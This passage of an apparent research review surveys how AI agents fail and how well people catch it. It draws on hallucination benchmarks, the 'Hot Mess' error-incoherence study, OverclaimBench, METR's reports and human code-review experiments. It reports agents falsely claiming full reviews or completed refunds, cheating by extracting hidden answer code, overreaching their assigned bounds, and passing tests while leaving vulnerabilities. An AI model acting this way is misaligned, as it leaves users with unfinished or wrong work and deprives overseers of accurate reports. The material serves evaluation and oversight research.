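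When the test first appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. This fits the pattern Zhou and colleagues described, because the strongest model almost never declined to answer.

The pattern no longer holds. Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, cut the rate by 38 percentage points (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered 4 percentage points more questions correctly, so its lower rate was not simply the result of answering less often. By autumn, two Google models had the lowest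 rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

A model can guess less without being among the strongest. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, xAI's Grok 4.20 guessed wrongly on only about a fifth of the questions it couldn't answer, a record low in the spring of 2026. It scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, while the leaders scored 57. Differences this large, in both directions, suggest that a developer's training choices matter as well as the model's capability.

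The published scores also allow the 1,000-task comparison to be repeated with real data. Besides the hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or only partly answered.

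Someone who accepted every full answer would be misled about 24% of the time by Fable 5.1 and about 7% of the time by Carbon, although Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers. Carbon does better on this measure because it turns silent errors into visible ones. In the invented example, the more capable agent's accepted work was slightly safer, but here the more knowledgeable model's accepted answers are more than three times as likely to be wrong.

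These percentages apply only to a deliberately hard test. The current version leaves out questions that most models already answered correctly, so error rates in everyday use should be lower, and scores from before October 2026 are not strictly comparable with later ones.

Guessing a fact is also different from guessing what somebody wants. A model could learn to admit that it doesn't know a date and still assume that "paginate" means infinite scroll. There is less evidence on how wrong guesses about what people want change from one generation of models to the next, and that evidence is mixed.

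OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed the bounds of its assignment when the task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, at least in this kind of overreach.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression, not a count of failures, but it concerns one of the most capable models available, and thezvi had thought such problems were over.

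### Consistent and erratic failure

People who expect capable agents to fail by pursuing wrong goals also assume that the failures have a pattern, since an agent with a wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. If capable agents instead fail erratically, "wrong goal" is a poor description of their failures.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested the view that stronger systems mostly fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, and found a good deal of erratic failure. The research, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is the main evidence against that view.

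Their method is to give a model the same task many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the amount by which individual results scatter around that average. An agent that always responds to "could we paginate?" with an infinite scroll has a high bias and a low variance, if page buttons are the correct result. An agent that builds a scroll on one run, working buttons on the next and a broken page on the third has a high variance. The two parts add up to the whole:

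error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors are all scatter and cancel out on average.

For a single software test, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1. An agent that passes six times out of ten averages 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.

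| Passes in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

An agent that improves from six passes out of ten to nine makes a quarter as many errors, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The measure describes what the remaining errors are like, not how many there are.

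The researchers applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real reported bugs that the models had to fix as coding agents, and questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the coding tasks, they recorded which of the project's tests each patch passed, and for multiple choice they used a version of the formula that uses probabilities.

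Their clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held across all the tasks and models. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were more erratic than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

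The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions, which they sorted by how long the largest model's reasoning was, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as erratic or became more so, though that trend was noisy. Both bias and variance fell on those questions, but bias fell faster.

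Hägele and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial setting, where they trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models got closer to the bottom, and most of the improvement came from lower bias. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

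They conclude that failures by advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unwanted goal. For example, a power station might black out because its AI operator lost track of its task, not because the operator was trying to cause a blackout. They still consider faulty rewards a serious danger, and think their results make research on that problem relatively more important.

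### Criticisms of the hot mess result

The paper drew quick objections on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. RobertM (2026) made the most detailed one in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, arguing that the results on model size did not support the way the paper and its blog post presented them. For example, as Google's Gemma 3 models grew larger, their error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. RobertM accepted that the researchers could honestly have reported an effect of task length.

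Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the relationship with size is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. He said the effect of length is extremely robust. The two sides are fairly close on the data, and neither thinks larger models are erratic in all cases.

They disagree more about what the measure means for safety. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, yet it hardly ever fails. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A superhuman system could have high error-incoherence because it had few errors left, and still be just as able to carry out a plan.

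Sohl-Dickstein answered that the imagined model would still be safer, because its wrong goals would differ between copies and over time. That would help if serious harm required many copies to work together. However, the experiments compare separate runs, and an agent that picks a different wrong goal each time might stick to it until the run ends. Another author agreed in the discussion that the team had not studied whether errors within a single run resemble one another, and that "coherence" had been a confusing word. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

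Variation isn't always a fault. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable. A good poker player bluffs with some hands and not others, which would look incoherent to anyone who expected the same play every time.

Others questioned the result on length. One commenter thought it almost inevitable, since people and models both make more mistakes on harder tasks, and nobody had given a reason to expect consistent misalignment to increase at the same pace. The comparison between attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for that comparison. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the nature of the question, whichever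 model was answering it.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that a single figure for incoherence combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

For wrong-goal failures, it matters more that the coding measure records only which tests a patch passes. If an agent fails a test ten times, each time because of a different blunder, the record shows ten zeros. The variance is then zero, and the agent appears perfectly consistent even though it was not pursuing any particular goal. A high bias therefore does not show that an agent has a stable wrong goal.

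The opposite problem arises when an agent games the tests, for example by storing the expected answers, because it then passes everything and has no measured error. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They believe that the rewards for their chosen tasks were not meaningfully faulty, and they split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. Where the objective is poor, they expect the second part to dominate as models become more capable, because better training reduces both the variance and the model's departure from its objective. Their account therefore implies that a very capable agent with a badly chosen reward would fail consistently, as Pan and colleagues' agents did when they parked on the ramp.

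Hägele and colleagues also needed tasks with clear targets, because measuring an answer's error requires knowing the correct answer. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. Like many requests people make of agents, the request to paginate the meme page has no known correct answer. The researchers did not investigate why longer runs are more erratic, though they suggest that small random deviations build up when nothing corrects them.

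*The Hot Mess of AI* is good evidence that long tasks produce erratic failures, and therefore that many failures of capable agents are not wrong-goal failures. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent misreads an ambiguous request the same way every time, or learns to satisfy a poor proxy.

### What repeated runs can reveal

The distinction matters in practice because simply averaging several answers reduces erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of *E*. The variance fell to about 1/*E* of its original size, but the bias did not change.

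error after averaging = bias² + variance / *E*.

Suppose a model starts with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, for a total error of 0.20. Averaging four answers cuts the error to 0.08, and averaging 16 cuts it to 0.05, but averaging more answers can't bring it below 0.04.

A reviewer can catch random errors by comparing several versions of a website, even though websites can't be averaged. If an agent goes wrong at random in one run out of ten, the chance that at least two of three independent runs go wrong is only 2.8%. Even then, the wrong versions will probably differ from each other, and the disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to look closer. But an agent that always takes "paginate" to mean infinite scroll will produce three websites with infinite scroll. The reviewer may take their agreement as confirmation, which is worse than seeing one website and remaining unsure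 about it. A different model might produce a different result, unless it misreads the word in the same way.

Some real failures look much more like the three scrolls. In Mehta's bug-fixing study, about two thirds of GPT-5's failed patches were for bugs that it never fixed, and variance accounts for less than a third of its error under the pass-or-fail formula. One repeated misreading and five different blunders would score the same under that formula, but the failed patches were similar to each other, which suggests misreading. This result comes from one model on a small set of Python bugs, so it doesn't overturn the broader pattern that Hägele and colleagues found. It does show that a capable agent's failures can be mostly consistent even on coding tasks with clear tests.

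Running an agent several times on the same request can sometimes expose a misreading. For example, the agent may build page buttons on some runs and continuous scrolling on others, which lets a reviewer see that the request was ambiguous. This works only if the agent's interpretation varies between runs. Training that makes a model more consistent could remove this warning without making its usual interpretation any more likely to be right.

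It is also not always possible to rerun an agent under the same conditions. A coding agent can start over from a fresh copy of the project, but an agent that has sent an email or moved money cannot restore the conditions it started from. The alternative is to run the agent several times in a simulation first, which helps only if the simulation includes situations where the agent's goal and the intended goal lead to different actions.

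Langosco and colleagues found their CoinRun agent's wrong goal by moving the coin. They would have learned very little from a thousand more runs on the original levels, where the coin was always at the end.

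## How often do agents report success they have not achieved?

Langosco and colleagues could watch their agent run past the coin, but people who give an agent an afternoon's work rarely watch it. They read the message it sends when it stops, then decide whether to merge the code or tell a customer that the refund is on its way. The full record may contain hundreds of commands and search results, and reading all of it would take up most of the time the agent saved.

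The developer of the meme site found out about the infinite scroll because the agent described it accurately. Developers lose that way of finding out when an agent's report is inaccurate. Tang and colleagues classed 22.58% of the episodes in their complaint-based count as inaccurate self-reports. To count inaccurate reports that no developer noticed, researchers have to compare an agent's report with a log of its actions or with the state it left things in.

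### Files that the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used the log in their test, OverclaimBench, which consists of five review tasks. Agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files for a task fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers did not sabotage the tools or pressure the agents to lie, and they told the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

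Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unopened. The researchers used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results, even if the line came from a search or a helper agent.

The agent skipped at least one file in 774 reviews. In 409 of these incomplete reviews it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 152. A supervisor who trusted every report that admitted no gap would have accepted 988 reviews, 63% of them incomplete.

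The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete, admitted this in 25 and falsely claimed a full review in the other 36. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims in 82 incomplete reviews, but in 54 it did not mention the gap. GPT-5.6 Luna admitted a gap in three of 78 cases. When they left a review incomplete, stronger models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than weaker ones to admit it.

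Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a security hole that a reader can find only by connecting information from several files. They checked whether the agent's final work mentioned each defect.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
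| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so the misses came largely from unread text, not from the false claim. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were harder to find, but their readers knew that the remaining files still needed review. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, and some of them had read less than half of the text.

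Using helper agents made reviews more complete but did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use helpers in some runs and forbade it in others. The models were more likely to open every file when they had helpers. When they missed files, the Claude models gave misleading reports more often with helpers than without them, and the GPT models did so nearly every time in both conditions. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on its helpers' claims without checking them, which may be part of the reason.

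These results do not show what the agents "knew". An agent that lost track of which files it had opened, or that trusted a helper's account, would get the same score as one that stated something it could have recognised as false. Smyth and colleagues chose a measure that requires no judgement about intent, and it also does not assess whether the delivered work was right.

The researchers made the sets of files large and tangled because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% is not a rate for everyday work. They also developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, and newer models have appeared since. The test does show that agents misreport long, tedious work even when no tool is broken and they are able to do the task.

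### Refunds that nobody issued

Sometimes an agent's report of success can be checked against what actually changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests to an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. In one failure, the agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database contained no such change.

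A program compared each conversation's final database with the correct one, so Advani knew which conversations had failed. To find false successes among the 1,730 failures, Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure such as "I cannot". A person checked 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. In about a fifth of the failures, the closing message contained both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani left those as ambiguous.

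| | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes, as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| False successes, as a share of apparent successes | 11% | 12% | 0.4% |

The last row, calculated from Advani's counts, shows false successes as a share of real and false successes combined, which is closer to what a supervisor needs to know. An airline manager who believed every confident closing message would be wrong about one time in nine, because most of the conversations succeeded. The true figure is somewhat higher if some of the ambiguous messages also misled people.

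False success may have been so rare in the telecoms tasks because the simulated customer could independently check the state of things, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could change the records. Some telecoms tasks involved fixing faulty devices, and a customer who can see that the phone still has no signal will presumably say so. The agent then has to keep trying or give up openly. However, Advani makes no causal claim, since the telecoms figure rests on 15 cases in a single domain that differs from the others in several ways, including a failure rate only half as high.

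The share of failures that were false successes varied at least as much between models as between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Advani read some of that reasoning and found that the model gave reasons why the refund or cancellation should have gone through but did not check whether it had.

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated email, shopping and payment apps, where an agent ends by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs analyzed. The analysis excluded runs where the agent recorded nothing, as well as two agent designs that always record "success". The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o. Unexpectedly, the share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. On easy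 tasks, the agents typically made a few calls to look things up and then declared the job done.

Advani tried using other AI models to judge from the record whether the task had succeeded, but they did little better than chance.

### Tests that passed and holes that stayed

A report can also be true but misleading. An agent that writes "I fixed the vulnerability and all tests pass" may be right about the tests even though the vulnerability remains. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* tested seven agent systems on 150 security tasks. Of 1,030 usable results, automated security checks flagged 252 that had passed the functional tests, and manual review confirmed 170 of those as silent failures.

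In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a protection that the task required. In 36, it had added one that an attacker could get around, for example by comparing file paths as plain text. In the remaining 52, it had introduced a new vulnerability. Ten of those involved a password or signing key written directly into the code, often in login code that was otherwise correct.

Some of the systems divided the work among several agents with different roles, including a reviewer. In one case, the planning agent left out the requirement that users be able to read files only from a certain folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result because it did everything in the plan, even though the plan no longer served the purpose of the task.

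The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the results. That percentage is less informative than the kinds of failure and is not a general failure rate, because every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the study appeared, and the researchers picked many of the tasks to find more examples of certain failures.

### How an error turns into a report

Agents can also produce false reports by accident, when a fault early in a run reaches a model that writes fluently about whatever it receives. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) traces several such cases in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner the results by chat.

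One nightly job used a language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes, then called the model again to find themes across them. One night, a malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, and the server rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The program printed its errors to the same place as its results, so the error text was stored where the points of interest should have been. In the next stage, the model received these error messages with an instruction to find themes in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models), and the assistant sent this to its owner as a routine digest.

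No alarm went off, because each stage had received some text and passed some text on. For the most important fix, Wu changed one symbol in the code so that error messages went to a separate channel, where the model would never see them.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and found it in four of the assistant's 22 silent failures over eight weeks. Simple software can do this too. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a basic backup script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had run properly. The result looked normal enough that nobody noticed for weeks. In another incident, Wu's diagnostic tools lacked permission to inspect a failing backup disk and returned nothing, which the system recorded as "normal". That failure went undetected for 60 days.

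A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something looked odd. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none of them, but this is expected because a failure that the tests caught would not have been counted as silent. The data come from one person's system, and its owner classified the failures together with Claude, which also drafted the paper. The paper is useful for its detailed account of how errors become stories, but it provides little evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere.

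In Kraishan's experiment with sabotaged tools, agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. The explicit errors were a tool that timed out, one that had disappeared, and one that rejected the agent's instructions because a setting had been renamed. These errors call for different responses, yet agents noticed all three at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the presence of an error message and pay less attention to whether the content makes sense, which may explain why they miss wrong values. To notice one, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows. For example, it could check a fuel reading against the tank's capacity.

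The wrong values had little effect on what the agents did. Their final state matched that of a normal run in 60.4% of trials, compared with 63.3% for two normal runs. But an agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user misinforms them without changing the account, so a supervisor who checked the database, as Advani did, would find nothing wrong.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They were more likely to change their next step after a fault, but no more likely to reach the correct outcome. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning generally makes agents worse at detecting faults, though the result fits Advani's finding about Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

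### Training that rewards looking finished

Accidents of this kind don't explain why agents so often leave out bad news. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that training has given models a general tendency to try to look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing the task well. When a task is hard to check, the person or system grading it in training can easily mistake a polished account for a finished job, and training then reinforces writing polished accounts.

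The evidence is mostly Greenblatt's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and what other users told him. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

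Agents often admitted such failures when asked directly. One agent ran a script to set up some new machines, saw it fail and reported that the task was done, but readily acknowledged the failure when Greenblatt asked about it. These agents had the information they needed to report accurately, so simple ignorance probably doesn't explain their false reports. This also suggests that a supervisor should ask "did you complete everything?" before accepting the work. Automating the question was less successful. Greenblatt required an agent to declare that it had gone through a full checklist before it could stop, but sometimes the agent declared this without going through the list.

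Greenblatt compares the behaviour to motivated reasoning, in which a person half-believes a convenient excuse. He does not think these models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work on purpose. He also considers less worrying explanations. Some of the failures may be due to lack of ability, as when an agent relaxes the requirements of a hard problem because it hasn't understood them. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window ran out, so it may have learned to stop before it lost track of the task. Greenblatt's use of these models is also unusual, because he often leaves them to work alone for long periods on problems near the limit of their abilities. People who do routine programming with an agent and follow it closely should see fewer of these failures.

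Smyth and colleagues offer two versions of the training explanation for their results. The behavior may be specification gaming, if graders could not tell a full review from a convincing claim of one. Or it may be goal misgeneralization, if the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so that training never distinguished the goal of doing the work from the goal of reporting it done. The two goals lead to different behavior when the work gets tedious, because claiming to have read another 50 files takes much less effort than reading them.

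Some direct evidence supports specification gaming. According to OpenAI, which Smyth and colleagues cite, its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. That training did not carry over well to OverclaimBench, where the later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews could have been completed, though, so the models may have learned to admit when a task is impossible but not when they have left a possible one unfinished.

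Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix this, since customers dislike paying for unfinished work. For tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist where even experts disagree about the quality of the work. The OverclaimBench results, which include Opus 5, show that overselling was still common several months into that year, but the benchmark's tasks differ too much from Greenblatt's to settle the forecast.

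### Cheating on hard tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, had access to models that the public cannot use and reached a similar view of hard tasks. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no cases where an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list includes only known cases, so it does not measure how often they occur.

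METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods, rather than solving the problem within the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. The rate also depends on how the instructions are worded.

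METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

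Even the first estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers none of the three reliable. But someone who checked only whether the model passed would have credited it with more than 20 times the ability that METR's usual method found.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since a lower count could mean that a model cheats less or that people catch it less often. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

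## How well do people catch work that looks right but is wrong?

METR warned that a lower count of cheating might mean only that people catch less of it. The same is true of any failure that is counted only when someone notices it. To measure what share of errors people catch, researchers need to know about every error in advance, and the simplest way is to plant them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in code that an AI coding agent wrote for 36 programmers. Each programmer used the agent to produce six short Python functions of the kind a gym might need to run its classes. Two of the functions were correct. Two had an obvious defect that made them fail a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect and passed the checks.

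The programmers had a written brief listing all the requirements. They could read, edit and run the code, and question the agent about it. They had to get the checks to pass before handing over their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One of the functions works out how much each member owes. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge doesn't count. The planted defect makes the code ignore refunds, as if they were cancellations. If a member is charged $40 for a class and then gets a $40 refund, the total should be zero, but the code returns $40. Rerunning the example in the brief might not expose this, and testing a cancelled charge wouldn't, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To find the defect, a reviewer has to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

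Nine of the 12 programmers who got this version fixed it, the best result for any silent defect. The worst result was for a function that should merge overlapping classes in the same room. It also merged classes that ran back to back, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single two-hour class. One programmer in 12 fixed that. Overall, the programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

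### Where the checks fell short

In 65 of the 71 tasks where programmers missed a defect, they had done more to check the code than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used the programmers' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each review got.

| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
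| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the programmer never tested a specific requirement. Some asked the agent to "check" its code without telling it what to look for, which left the judgement to the system that had made the mistake. In five other failures, the programmer ran a test that exposed the defect and saw the result, but didn't realise it was wrong.

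The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was correct. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Average confidence was 4.08 even for the function that merged back-to-back classes, which almost everyone got wrong.

Asking programmers how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, at least for comparing one person's answers across tasks. Sixteen programmers caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel they had checked more thoroughly.

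Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the defect, so making everyone spend ten minutes would not necessarily lead them all to catch it. Programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

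The 39% detection rate is specific to this study. Rates for the six silent defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different set of six could have produced a very different average. The sample was small, and 23 of the 36 programmers rated themselves as intermediate. At least one said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more serious work more carefully.

In other respects, the programmers had an easier job than most people who supervise agents. The functions were short enough to read in full, and a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. The defects were also coding errors, not wrong goals. A reviewer with a complete brief can check code against it line by line, but a colleague reviewing the meme page would have only the word "pagination" to check it against.

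### Trust after a run of good work

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they checked a system's work at first, then left it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Researchers who study how people work with machines use "complacency" to mean monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes the resulting errors to how people divide their limited attention. This explanation fits the oversight of AI agents well, since people generally delegate work so they can attend to something else.

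In the programming experiment, programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they had one correct task in between. A single good result may therefore be enough to restore people's trust and make them less watchful. But those 11 cases came from just six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Across all tasks, programmers were no better at fixing silent defects after an obvious failure (40%) than before one (39%).

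*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why supervising a machine is difficult. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by in case something goes wrong. The paper points out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

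This applies to people who watch an agent work, but less to people who review finished code, which they can look at for as long as they want. The approval prompt may be the modern equivalent of the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop paying attention to what they are approving.

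Bainbridge also argued that operators lose the skills they need to step in, because they no longer practise them. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents have the same effect on their users. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their own coding was getting rusty. This loss of skill is plausible, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI. It does not measure how much worse people get at reviewing agents' work over time.

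Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies more directly to agents. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is working properly. The operator can't follow every decision, so they can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. One programmer in the 2026 experiment described being in much the same position. They understood what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, and they accepted it after running the tests.

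Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Some control systems instead compensated for a developing fault so well that operators saw no sign of it until it was out of control. A language model follows Bainbridge's advice when it admits it doesn't know an answer, but an agent goes against it when it silently fills a gap in its instructions with a reasonable guess.

### Rare errors

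People are also more likely to overlook something when it is rare. In a 2005 mock baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also tend to miss rare targets.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and instead attributed most misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

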